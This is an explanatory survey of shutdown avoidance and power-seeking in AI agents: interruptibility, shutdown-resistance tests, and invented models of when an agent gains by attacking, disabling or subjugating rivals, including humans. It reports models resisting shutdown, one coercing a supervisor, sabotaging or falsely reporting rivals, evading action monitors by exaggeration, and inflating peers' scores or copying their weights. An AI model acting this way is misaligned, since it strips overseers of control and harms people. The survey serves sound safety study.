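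A note added in 2023 limits Turner's essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly in response to reward without building a model of the world. Even this narrower claim is disputed. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who maintains that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Language models complicate the argument further because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they could have thoughts about reward early enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen those thoughts. Turner noted in the essay that starting from a language model would change the analysis but did not work out how.

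If Turner is right, counting the reward functions that designers might use in training doesn't tell us how many goals agents might have. This weakens the link between the theorems and trained systems, but it does not remove the incentive to avoid shutdown. A robot that cares about rubbish and plans ahead still has to be running to pick it up. Turner reasons similarly in the essay that such a robot would decide against pressing its own reward button, because the reward might change its values and lead it to put away less rubbish. The researcher Quintin Pope, whom Turner quotes, adds that the robot might well want to control the button to stop other people from changing its values.

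### Interruptions during training

An agent can also learn to avoid an off switch during training without planning to, if interruptions lower the rewards it learns from. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in 2016 and called a learning agent "safely interruptible" if interruptions do not stop it from learning the policy that would be best without them. In their model, an interruption temporarily forces the agent to take a different action, and the agent continues learning afterwards.

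Whether this distorts learning depends on the update rule. Two standard algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and arriving in a new state s′, each moves its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′), the value of continuing with the best action.
- Sarsa uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually takes next.

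Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn about the best policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including anything people force it to do.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for delivering a parcel. It can take a corridor and deliver the parcel on its second step, or take a detour and deliver it on its third. Half the time, an operator in the corridor makes the robot turn back, which ends the trip with no reward. At γ = 0.9, the algorithms learn these values:

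| Algorithm | Corridor | Detour | Learned choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.90 | 0.81 | corridor |
| Sarsa | 0.45 | 0.81 | detour |
| Sarsa with correction | 0.90 | 0.81 | corridor |

The interruptions don't affect what Q-learning learns, because its target uses the best action in the corridor, which is to go forward. Sarsa averages over going forward and turning back, so it learns to avoid the operator. Orseau and Armstrong correct Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the update with the action the agent's own policy would have chosen.

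Q-learning has this property only if the operator sometimes lets the robot through, since otherwise the robot never learns what going forward is worth. When the operator does intervene, the training data must also record that the robot turned back. If they instead record that the robot went forward and the trip ended, Q-learning treats the operator as an ordinary hazard and values the corridor at 0.45 too. The earlier off-switch calculations treat shutdown as this kind of hazard by including it in the transition probabilities, so Q-learning would learn to disable the switch whenever that is optimal.

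*AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments that DeepMind researchers released in 2017, includes one in which an agent can disable its off switch. The agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal, and on the way it passes a square where it may be interrupted and held for the rest of the episode. It can prevent the interruption by making a short detour to press a button. If training counts the rewards from interrupted episodes, the agent has an incentive to learn the detour.

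The distinction still matters for language models, since the usual policy-gradient methods are on-policy. If people interrupt some training runs and the interrupted runs score badly, training will reinforce whatever made interruptions less likely, unless developers correct for this. A safe update rule also doesn't protect against an agent that plans, because the agent can predict an interruption and calculate what it would lose, even if no interruption has ever affected its training.

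### Shutdown tests on language models

Most of the recent evidence comes from giving language models a task and telling them partway through that they are about to be shut down. In 2026, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research published the best-known test, which Thorstad discusses in detail. They asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

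Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues then told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 per cent for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interrupted their work lowered Grok 4's rate only to 67 per cent. It fell to 2 per cent only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

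*The Law of Stop* reports that Schlatter and colleagues also found models consistently more likely to resist a shutdown command when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. One would expect the opposite, because developers can use the system prompt for standing instructions, which models should normally treat as having more authority than a user's message.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the same setup in 2025, after Palisade first reported its results. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. The resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Thorstad, the team also eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining how they should allow the shutdown.

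In another variation, the team told the models that they were being shut down to be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, and again no model resisted. This result is harder to reconcile with a desire to survive, which should have made the models resist more. It is consistent with wanting only to get the problems solved, since the replacement could solve them.

Thorstad interprets the original result similarly. The models had a task and, at first, no request to put shutdown ahead of it. Thorstad compares them to a dog that would like to eat something found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that this was a single study of a single task, and that one model out of thirteen accounted for most of the stubborn resistance. This last point applies to the results after the models had clear instructions. Without those instructions, three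 models resisted almost every time.

In a 2025 test that Thorstad also describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails about its planned shutdown and tried to coerce the supervisor responsible into cancelling it. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, asked a very small model to choose between stopping and continuing in imagined scenarios. Davaripour changed the model's internal activations to push it towards stopping, then tested it on 192 new scenarios, half of them about shutdown. The model's choice changed in only two scenarios, and in each only when the two answers were in one particular order. Davaripour warns that choosing to continue does not imply a motive to survive.

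*The Law of Stop* lists three weaknesses of such tests: the dilemmas are stylised, models often suspect they are being tested, and nobody knows how often the same behaviour occurs in ordinary use. *ShutdownMod* (October 2026) makes the situations more realistic by inserting a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents at work, including logs from real software developers. It covers six scenarios based on plausible real-world interruptions and seven models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also examines how easily models can recognise the scenarios as tests.

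### Comparing the tests with the theory

The tests provide evidence about whether trained systems have goals like those in the MDP models, and whether they act on them. They cannot confirm or refute the theorems about MDPs. The theorems are about how many reward functions favour resistance, while each test gives a system one task in one situation. A resistance rate of 90 per cent therefore does not mean that 90 per cent of goals favour resistance.

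The task-completion explanation overlaps with instrumental convergence. A model that gets past a shutdown to finish its maths problems behaves like the coffee robot, which avoids shutdown only because it has coffee to make. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority is like adding a large penalty C for disabling the switch, and this almost always stopped o3 and GPT-5 from resisting. The evidence therefore fits a narrow form of instrumental convergence, in which the instructions supply the goal. It gives much less support to the idea that training has given these models a lasting goal that makes them resist shutdown even when clearly told not to.

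Ambiguous instructions could also lead a model to resist without weighing what it would gain or lose. It might treat the notice as an obstacle because its training rewarded it for getting past obstacles. To distinguish this from planning, an experiment would have to vary the quantities in the off-switch calculation. Suppose shutdown is certain and getting past it takes as much effort as solving one problem. A planner that values only solved problems gains nothing by resisting with one problem left, but a great deal with fifty left. It should also resist less often if an attempt is likely to fail, or if another system will finish the work. A model that resists equally often in all these cases is not making the calculation.

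Low rates are hard to interpret for a different reason. A model that recognises a test may comply because it expects resistance to lead to retraining. Similarly, the earlier robot, whose switch people press only for bad behaviour, sometimes behaved well only because it could not disable the switch. A test that never gives a model a convincing chance to resist successfully cannot distinguish a model that complies for such reasons from one that accepts shutdown.

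## When removing or subduing a rival is the best policy

Other agents can make an agent do worse even if none of them controls an off switch. A rival might attack the agent, compete with it or hold resources it could use. The simplest way to study this in an MDP is to treat the rival as a fixed part of the environment, like the person who pressed the robot's switch at random. The rival then has a fixed chance of starting a fight and a fixed chance of losing one, whatever the agent plans. Real rivals respond to threats, so modeling them requires a game with two decision-makers.

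The small models below are illustrations invented for this text. They are not published results, and their numbers are not estimates for any real system.

### The basic threshold

Suppose the agent receives a reward of s per step while it coexists with a rival. It can instead attack, which takes one step and gives no reward during that step. With probability q the attack succeeds, and the agent receives 1 per step from then on. Otherwise the rival destroys the agent, which then receives 0 forever.

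Coexistence is worth s/(1 − γ) and an attack is worth qγ/(1 − γ), so attacking is optimal exactly when

qγ > s

At γ = 0.95, a successful attack is worth 19. If s is 0.5, coexistence is worth 10, so attacking is better only if it succeeds with probability above 0.53. If trade with the rival raises s to 0.8, coexistence is worth 16 and the threshold rises to 0.84. Once s reaches 0.95, even an attack that is certain to succeed is no better than coexistence, because of the lost step.

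Far-sightedness matters much less here than it did for the off switch. As γ approaches 1, the threshold only falls towards s, because a longer future increases the agent's potential gains and losses in the same proportion.

The consequences of defeat matter more. If s is 0.5 and a failed attack leaves the agent with 0.4 per step instead of destroying it, the threshold falls from 0.53 to 0.21, because the agent then loses little by failing.

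The agent's chances of winning may also change over time. Saklakov notes that waiting could be better if the agent were becoming more capable. With s at 0.8 and q at 0.9, attacking now is worth 17.1, which is more than permanent coexistence. But if q will rise to 0.99 in five steps, coexisting until then and attacking afterwards is worth about 18.2. An agent that is at peace today may therefore be following a policy that ends in an attack. If its chances are about to get worse, it has an incentive to attack before they do.

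### Striking first

If the rival destroys the agent with probability d per step during coexistence, coexistence is worth s/(1 − γ(1 − d)). With s = 0.8 and d = 0.05, its value at γ = 0.95 falls from 16 to 8.2, and the probability of winning above which the agent should attack falls from 0.84 to 0.43. The agent should therefore attack even if it is somewhat more likely to lose than to win. This incentive to strike first exists even if the agent has no hostility toward the rival.

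Far-sightedness now has a large effect:

| Discount factor | Success needed, no danger | Success needed, d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89% | 61% |
| 0.95 | 84% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 81% | 14% |
| 0.999 | 80% | 1.6% |

If the rival has a 5 per cent chance of destroying the agent at each step, it will almost certainly do so eventually. An agent that cares about the distant future will therefore try to remove or subdue the rival even with a low chance of success. The off-switch calculation is the special case in which s and q are both 1 and the danger is the chance of shutdown.

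The incentive to attack depends on victory ending the danger. If the same 5 per cent risk came from another source and victory did not reduce it, the threshold at γ = 0.95 would be 0.89, slightly higher than with no danger. An agent with many rivals may therefore gain little security by removing one.

A rival can also make itself safer by becoming less threatening. If the agent's attack would succeed with probability 0.7, coexistence at s = 0.8 is better than attacking when d is below about 1.1 per cent.

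### Eliminating, disabling and subjugating

So far a successful attack has removed the rival altogether. An agent could also aim for less:

- Eliminating the rival gives the agent everything, which pays 1 per step with no further danger.
- Disabling it removes its ability to harm the agent but leaves it in place, so the agent goes on earning s.
- Subjugating it makes it work for the agent, which pays more than 1 per step but carries a risk of revolt.

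Disabling a rival is useful only if the rival is dangerous. If d is 0, the agent gives up a step of income and gains nothing. With s at 0.8 and d at 0.05, disabling is worth attempting if it succeeds with probability above 0.54, assuming that failure is again fatal. This threshold is higher than the 0.43 for elimination because the agent gains less from disabling. But disabling may be much easier. If it would succeed with probability 0.9 and elimination with probability 0.6, disabling is worth 13.7 and elimination 11.4. Cutting off someone's access to a control panel is an example of disabling, and an agent that can do it reliably has less reason to do anything more harmful.

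For subjugation, suppose that the subdued rival adds 0.3 per step to the agent's income, but revolts with probability v per step, and that a revolt ends the agent. Measured from the first step after a victory, the values at γ = 0.95 are:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Elimination | 20.0 |
| Subjugation, v = 0.01 | 21.8 |
| Subjugation, v = 0.02 | 18.8 |

Subjugation is better than elimination if v, the chance of revolt per step, is below about 1.6 per cent. In general, if the rival adds k per step, the condition is v < k(1 − γ)/γ. More far-sighted agents tolerate less risk of revolt, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is only 0.3 per cent. The agent might also give up some reward to guard its captive. If giving up 0.1 per step reduced v from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, subjugation at γ = 0.95 would be worth 21.9, again more than elimination.

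### Taking resources from a region

The threshold qγ > s does not explain why victory would be worth more than coexistence. One possible reason is that the rival holds resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, set out in full the regional model that Thorstad criticises. They argue against the idea that a powerful machine with no interest in people would leave them alone.

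At every step of the model, the agent divides its resources among the regions of the universe and chooses an action in each. Its resources, which can include energy, matter and technology, determine which actions are available, and an action can use up resources or produce new ones. When the agent stops, it assigns a utility to the final state of each region and adds up the utilities. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility.

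The argument relies on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. They prove two results about an agent that is indifferent to the region:

1. If the plan needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.
2. If the extra resources also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

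The proof of the second result compares the best strategy that takes nothing from the region with one that adds the cheap lunch. Because the agent is indifferent to the region, nothing it does there changes its utility there, while the extra resources raise its utility elsewhere, so the strategy that takes nothing cannot be optimal. A third theorem extends this to agents that do care about the region, but by less than they could gain elsewhere.

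Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or use one unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. Suppose people live in a four-bit region the agent doesn't care about, and the regions it does care about contain six 0s. Without touching the human region, the agent can burn three of the six 0s and flip the other three, ending with three 1s. If it burns all four human bits, it needs to burn only one of the six 0s and can flip the other five, ending with five 1s.

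An agent can value the state of a region without valuing what its inhabitants want, so caring about the human region does not solve the problem in this example. If the agent also wants 1s there, an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0 in the region and turns the rest into 1s or burns them, so people who liked the pattern 0101 lose it.

### What the model assumes about trade and conquest

Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly agree with earlier writers who argued that trade and cooperation are useful for most goals. Their agent trades when trade is the best way to get resources, and stops trading when force would yield more. They think it reasonable to expect a machine to trade while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but they expect it to use force if it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a position from which others could not stop it.

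Benson-Tilsen and Soares also reject the argument that an agent would spare Earth because space contains far more resources. The agent could take both, so anyone who expects it to spare Earth has to argue that taking Earth's resources would use up more than the agent gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible. They cite estimates that each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter.

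The energy figures measure what there is to take, but the resources needed to take it depend on resistance, which the theorems mostly leave out. Only the agent makes choices, and the result of each action is certain. The formal definition of a cheap lunch also requires every step to return whatever it used, so a war that consumes resources for years before returning them does not qualify. Even solar panels, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares offer as an illustration because they later return the energy spent on them, do not strictly qualify.

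In the threshold model, this is close to assuming that q is 1 and that the attack takes no time. The agent then attacks whenever s is below 1, meaning whenever it would gain anything at all. The theorems give good reason to think that indifference offers people no protection against an agent that can easily take what it wants. They don't establish how often an agent can do this, and their conclusion holds even if an optimal strategy takes only a single unit.

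### The conjecture about accumulating resources

In their paper's closing discussion, Turner and colleagues conjecture more broadly that far-sighted agents acting optimally would usually gather resources at other agents' expense. They describe this as an extrapolation from their results, and admit that they have no formal account of "if, when, or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower other agents".

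In experiments on games between a human and a software agent, the agent behaved like an adversary when it minimised the human's empowerment, a measure of control older than POWER, and was helpful when it maximised it. These experiments support the view that losing power is bad for the human, but they do not show that an agent seeking POWER for itself would take it from others.

Their main theorem also does not apply when the result of a fight is uncertain. It requires the long-run options on one side to contain a copy of those on the other, made by swapping states. If an attack can fail, every option that begins with an attack is a gamble between a state the agent wants and defeat. Swapping states cannot turn a certain outcome into a gamble, so the theorem cannot be used to rank attacking above coexistence, however many states victory would make available.

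Uncertainty can also reverse the majority. Suppose that an agent maximising average reward can settle in any of three states if it coexists, or any of nine others if it attacks and wins, and that defeat is a single further state. If all thirteen rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the share of reward functions that favour attacking is:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Attack optimal |
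|---|---|
| 100% | 75% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 70% | 50% |
| 50% | 39% |

If victory is certain, the agent goes to the best of the twelve states, nine of which it can reach only by attacking. If the attack is as likely to fail as to succeed, most reward functions favour peace, even though victory offers three times as many states to settle in. The conjecture may still hold for agents that can gain resources without much risk. This fits Tarsney's view that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

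### Reasons to leave a rival alone

Trade protects a rival by raising s, the agent's income per step from coexistence. If the rival poses no threat, this protection is complete once s reaches γ. A more capable agent may no longer need what the rival supplies, however, and a trading partner can still be dangerous. If the rival has a 5 per cent chance per step of destroying the agent (d = 0.05) and γ = 0.95, the agent gains by attacking once q exceeds 0.54, even at s = 1, where victory would bring no extra income. Trade works better if it also gives both sides a reason to keep d low.

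The agent may also care what happens to the rival, as do the power-seeking states that Cappelen and colleagues describe. A little concern is enough to prevent an attack when peace is already nearly as good as victory, but not when the agent has a great deal to gain. Suppose that both sides earn s per step at peace and nothing during an attack, after which the winner earns 1 per step and the loser 0. Suppose also that the agent values the rival's income at a fraction w of its own. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95 and a probability of q = 0.9 that the agent wins, a weight w of about 0.08 prevents an attack if s is 0.8. If s is 0.5, the weight has to be about 0.88.

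Gallow questions whether removing other agents gives an agent more options, since other deliberating agents tend to force it to make more decisions. If the numbers in the example with random rewards are swapped, so that nine lasting states are available at peace and three after victory, even a certain victory is optimal for only 25 per cent of reward functions. A defender of the conjecture could answer that facing more decisions is different from having more outcomes to choose from, since a rival that blocks the agent's plans may force many decisions on it but leave it few good results. Whether removing a rival expands the agent's options therefore depends on whether the rival makes more outcomes possible than it prevents.

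Besides coexisting with a rival or attacking it, an agent can withdraw. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that models such as Saklakov's leave out this option because they treat Earth as the only place worth controlling. A machine does not need air or farmland, and could gradually build an industrial base in space. At first it would depend on Earth for precision parts and equipment, so conflict would be especially harmful to it and cooperation especially useful. As it became more independent, people would be less able to shut it down, and it would have less reason to fight them. Potapov presents this as a qualitative argument, not a theorem.

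The threshold model gives some idea of when withdrawal helps. With s = 0.8, d = 0.05 and γ = 0.95 again, staying put is worth 8.2. Suppose the agent earns only 0.6 per step and remains in danger while it withdraws, then earns 0.8 per step in complete safety.

| Steps needed to withdraw | Value of withdrawing | Success needed to prefer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12.0 | 63% |
| 10 | 9.7 | 51% |
| 20 | 7.4 | 43% (staying is better) |

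A quick exit makes attack considerably less attractive, but one that takes 20 steps is worse than staying and doesn't change the threshold. Potapov thinks an autonomous base on Mars could take decades or a century. The danger might decline gradually during that time, though, which would make a slow withdrawal more valuable.

Independence also changes what the agent risks by attacking later. Potapov expects the motives for conflict to fade once people can no longer threaten the machine or deny it resources. In the model, if defeat is still fatal, this safety raises the chance of success the agent needs before attacking is worthwhile back to 84 per cent. But an agent with a secure base elsewhere might survive defeat. If it could still earn a reward of 0.6 per step after losing, it would gain by attacking once its chance of success exceeded about 61 per cent.

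## When the rival also chooses: games between agents

So far the rival has attacked with a fixed probability, whatever the agent was planning. A real rival may attack because it expects an attack. Modeling this requires a stochastic game, in which each player has its own reward function.

If we fix the policies of all players but one, the game becomes an MDP for the remaining player, and an optimal policy in this MDP is a best response to the others' policies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which every policy is a best response to the rest, so no player can gain by changing only its own policy.

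### Peace and war between the same two agents

For illustration, suppose that two identical agents each earn 0.8 per step at peace, with γ at 0.95. An agent that attacks alone wins with probability 0.7. If both attack at once, each wins with probability 0.5. As before, neither earns anything during the attack, after which the winner earns 1 per step and the loser 0. The values for one of the agents are:

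| | Rival never attacks | Rival attacks at once |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at peace | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Attack at once | 13.3 | 9.5 |

Each agent does best to stay peaceful if its rival does and to attack if its rival attacks, so the game has a peaceful equilibrium and a violent one. The peaceful equilibrium is fragile because an agent does better to strike first if it believes that its rival has more than about a 1.8 per cent chance of attacking at each step. Neither agent is hostile to the other, and both are worse off at war. Whether attacking is optimal therefore depends on what each agent expects the other to do, as well as on the rewards and transition probabilities.

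POWER measures how well an agent could do on average over many reward functions. In an MDP, each reward function gives a state one optimal value. In this game, the same rewards can give an equilibrium value of 16 or 9.5, so POWER is undefined until we specify how the other players behave.

### POWER in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (2021), dealt with this by making the other players' behaviour part of the definition. Alex Turner was the project's mentor. The setting is a Bayesian game, which the players play only once. Each player i privately learns its type tᵢ, which affects its rewards, and all players know the probability distribution that the types come from. They then choose their actions simultaneously. A strategy gives the probability of each action for each type, and σ is the list of everyone's strategies. The definition is

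POWER(i, σ) = E over tᵢ of [ max over aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

where fᵢ is the reward that player i can expect from action aᵢ if the others follow their strategies, σ₋ᵢ. The player's own strategy does not appear, so POWER measures how well the player could do and not how well it actually does. Somebody working on a team project has the most POWER if the teammates do whatever would help, and the least if they sabotage the work.

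The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In such a game,

POWER(1, σ) + POWER(2, σ) + … ≥ c

with equality exactly when σ is a Nash equilibrium. The proof has three steps:

1. A player's best available action earns at least as much as its actual strategy does, so its POWER is at least its expected reward.
2. The expected rewards add up to c, so the POWERs add up to at least c.
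3. The two totals are equal only if every player is already doing as well as it can against the others, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

Matching pennies is a simple example. Two players each show heads or tails. One gets 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and the other gets the opposite, so c is 0. Suppose both always show heads. The player who wants a match earns 1 and cannot do better, so their POWER is 1. The opponent earns −1 but could earn 1 by switching to tails, so the opponent's POWER is also 1, and the sum is 2. At equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probability. Neither can then gain by switching, so each has a POWER of 0 and the sum is 0. In general, the sum exceeds c by the total reward that players forgo through their mistakes.

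Stavrianos takes this as support for "power-scarcity", the idea that as agents get better at using their opportunities, one agent's gain in POWER tends to be another's loss. In the comments on the post, adamShimi objected that the theorem restates something obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game by definition leaves less for everyone else. Turner replied that instrumental convergence had also seemed obvious before anyone proved results about it, and that it was useful to get the expected conclusion from a measure that mirrors single-agent POWER. Turner had at first wrongly expected the POWERs to add up to c whatever the players did. Another reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it odd that total POWER is larger the worse everyone plays. Turner answered that poor play does leave opponents more openings.

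The objection that the theorem establishes little seems right to me for conflict between people and machines. In a two-player constant-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected reward, so neither player can gain POWER by moving from one equilibrium to another. To show one player gaining POWER while the other loses it, we have to compare different games, such as games that start from different board positions. Most conflicts also aren't constant-sum. In the example above, peace is worth 32 to the two agents together and war only 19.

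Stavrianos suspected that at the opposite extreme, where players have identical rewards, each would have as much POWER as possible. But shared goals guarantee this only if the players coordinate. Suppose two players both get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 otherwise. If both choose B, neither can gain by switching alone, and each has a POWER of 1 instead of 2.

Stavrianos planned to extend the definition to stochastic games. Turner's copy of Stavrianos's post now opens with a warning that treating reward functions as goals is a misconception, in line with Turner's later essay on reward.

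### Training a machine against a frozen human

Edouard Harris and colleagues at the company Gladstone AI extended POWER to sequential games in 2022 by fixing the order in which the players learn. They model a human, H, and an AI system, A, that learns so much faster that H seems to stand still. The procedure has three steps:

1. A moves at random, like a part of nature. H learns an optimal policy in this world for each of many reward functions.
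2. The experimenters freeze H's policies. For each pair of reward functions, A learns the best response to H's frozen policy.
3. The POWER of each agent in a state is its average value there over all the pairs, with the same corrections as in the single-agent definition.

Each agent solves an ordinary MDP when its turn comes, so nobody has to choose between equilibria. The drawback is that H can never respond to what A has learned.

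The first experiments used a 3×3 grid in which two agents can share a cell, giving 81 joint states. When the agents always have identical rewards, their POWERs are identical in every state. H even has more POWER when A is in the central cell, where A has the most options, than when H is there itself. When their rewards are unrelated, the correlation between their POWERs across states is about −0.5, and H has the most POWER when it is in the centre and A is in a corner. A's POWER hardly depends on where H is, because A can exploit H's fixed policy from almost anywhere.

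Two agents with unrelated goals tend to value opposite situations, which Harris and colleagues call "instrumental misalignment-by-default." They then drew identical rewards for the two agents some of the time and unrelated rewards otherwise. The correlation between the agents' POWERs reached zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, so in this grid A's goals had to overlap somewhat with H's before their interests stopped conflicting. The 0.2 figure depends strongly on this way of mixing rewards.

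The two agents can walk through each other, but they still conflict because each agent's rewards depend on the positions of both. When A moves, H faces a new set of random rewards. If each agent's rewards had depended only on its own cell, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been zero. H also follows a policy it learned when A moved at random, so it loses more when A has many ways to depart from random movement. A human who could adapt would probably lose less.

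In a later set of experiments, Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used a 7×7 maze with 31 open cells and unrelated rewards. They also added a rule that the agents could not occupy the same cell, so that one could block the other's way. The correlations between the two agents' POWERs were:

| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Agents cannot overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
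| 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule reduces the conflict between short-sighted agents, because each loses options when the other is in the next cell, so both prefer to keep apart. It increases the conflict between far-sighted agents, because A can trap H. A's POWER is highest, and H's is especially low, when H is in the maze's dead-end corridor and A is close enough to block the exit. Evidence that A benefits from being able to trap H appeared quite suddenly as γ rose above about 0.9.

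This is the clearest example in the gridworlds of one agent gaining by subduing another. A's rewards depend partly on where H is, so if A can confine H, it controls more of what determines those rewards. This holds even though A does not want H to suffer and its goals are unrelated to H's. The reasoning would not apply to a rival whose position did not affect A's rewards.

Harris and simonsdsuo describe their findings as existence proofs based on "anecdotal examples", and they report only a few of the hundreds of experiments they ran. Their rewards are uniform and independent across states, while real rewards are sparser. In early tests, the results also depended strongly on which policy A followed during H's training. The setup reveals little about agents with incomplete information, which matters because two agents that want the same outcome might still fight if neither can tell what the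 other wants. It also assumes that the machine has the advantage.

### Do language models harm their rivals?

In 2026, several groups tested whether language-model agents harm or protect one another. The most direct test of incentives varied the reward. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model prepare separate software releases on a shared system. Each copy had instructions to handle only its own release, but the system also let it cancel the other's jobs. Its reward was

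Rᵢ = (1 − κ)Sᵢ + κ(50 + (Sᵢ − Sⱼ)/2)

where Sᵢ is its own score and Sⱼ the other agent's. At κ = 0 the agent's reward depends only on its own result, and at κ = 1 only on its lead over the other. Cancelling the other agent's work could reduce Sⱼ from 100 to 0, which is worth 50κ.

Kanchi also varied whether the list of suggested actions included this sabotage, and whether the list stated its consequence. Where the list included it, the number of episodes with sabotage, out of 52, was:

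| Reward and information | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own result, consequence unstated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result, consequence stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive, consequence unstated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive, consequence stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

When the list left sabotage out, no model used it, even with a competitive reward. The agents still had the tool they needed, and sabotage would have raised their reward just as much, so an optimal policy would have used it whether or not it was listed. These models respond to the incentive only when the list includes sabotage. A theorem about optimal policies would therefore have predicted far more sabotage than occurred.

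Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, refused the same profitable sabotage in all 100 episodes, mostly because it would harm the other agent. In terms of the attack threshold, they behaved as if they weighted the rival's interests heavily. Kanchi also tested monitors that blocked every action on another agent's work. In a second environment, where two agents shared a queue for urgent incidents, an agent could still delay its rival by exaggerating how serious its own incident was. The monitors did not detect this because the agent acted only on its own incident.

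*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes three simulated settings in which any agent could report another for breaking the rules. Under the simplest system, a single report removed the accused agent and reduced its later rewards to zero, so an agent could attack a rival easily and be certain to succeed. Half the agents came from models that Ye and Steinhardt had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, which makes models misbehave in other ways too.

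When these agents competed to sell products or attract chatbot users, they often filed false reports against rivals, though nobody had trained them to, and the system removed honest agents almost as fast as dishonest ones. When they shared a fishery, their reports were mostly accurate. An agent competing for customers benefits from the removal of any competitor, but in a fishery the agents worth removing are the ones that take too many fish. The same models thus attacked rivals roughly when their incentives favored it. Agents that only had a prompt to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery too. A system that tracked each agent's reliability and punished repeated false reports more heavily halved the rate at which honest agents were removed, for the same rate of removing dishonest ones.

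Some of the agents' hostility goes beyond what their incentives explain. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulated fifty language-model agents who review each other's papers, ten of them in two collusive rings. Ring members took 75 to 80 per cent of their opportunities to sabotage outsiders, against 12 to 20 per cent for reviewers outside the rings. Wanting their own papers accepted gives ring members some reason to do this. When the agents pursued only their own success, the gap shrank but remained, while a numerical agent that calculated its choices for the same goal showed no such gap. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) had earlier simulated agents that could attack each other or share energy, and found that their strategies differed from model to model.

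Models can also act against people to protect other models. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The prompts described past interactions with another model but contained no instruction to protect it. All eight models took steps to prevent its shutdown, at rates of up to 99 per cent, and they resisted their own shutdown more when another model was present. Their methods included inflating the other model's test scores and copying its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to another server, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026).

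Protecting a cooperative partner might be useful later, and the models protected cooperative partners more. But they also protected partners that they recognised as uncooperative, which is hard to explain as a means to the assigned task. An analysis that treats the two agents as rivals with unrelated goals would not have predicted this. The behaviour matters for oversight because developers often use one model to evaluate another.

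### Penalising other agents' power

Designers can also change the game by changing the rewards. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, start from the worry that efficient teams can depend too much on a single member. They define the power of agent j over agent i as the amount by which j could reduce i's expected return by acting against i for one step. Each agent then maximises

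task reward − λ × (others' power over it)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty and both terms are sums over time.

In their simplest example, action X earns 3 but lets the other player reduce this to 0, while action Y earns 2 whatever the other player does. With the penalty, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so the agent prefers Y, the safe action, once λ exceeds 1/3. The penalty has to apply in every state. If it applied only at the start, the agent would stop guarding against further misbehavior once the other player had misbehaved.

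Li and Dennis prove that an equilibrium exists under this objective. Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium in ordinary finite games, does not apply directly because the penalty depends on the players' policies. They therefore construct an equivalent game in which an adversary occasionally takes over another player for one step, and apply the theorem to that game.

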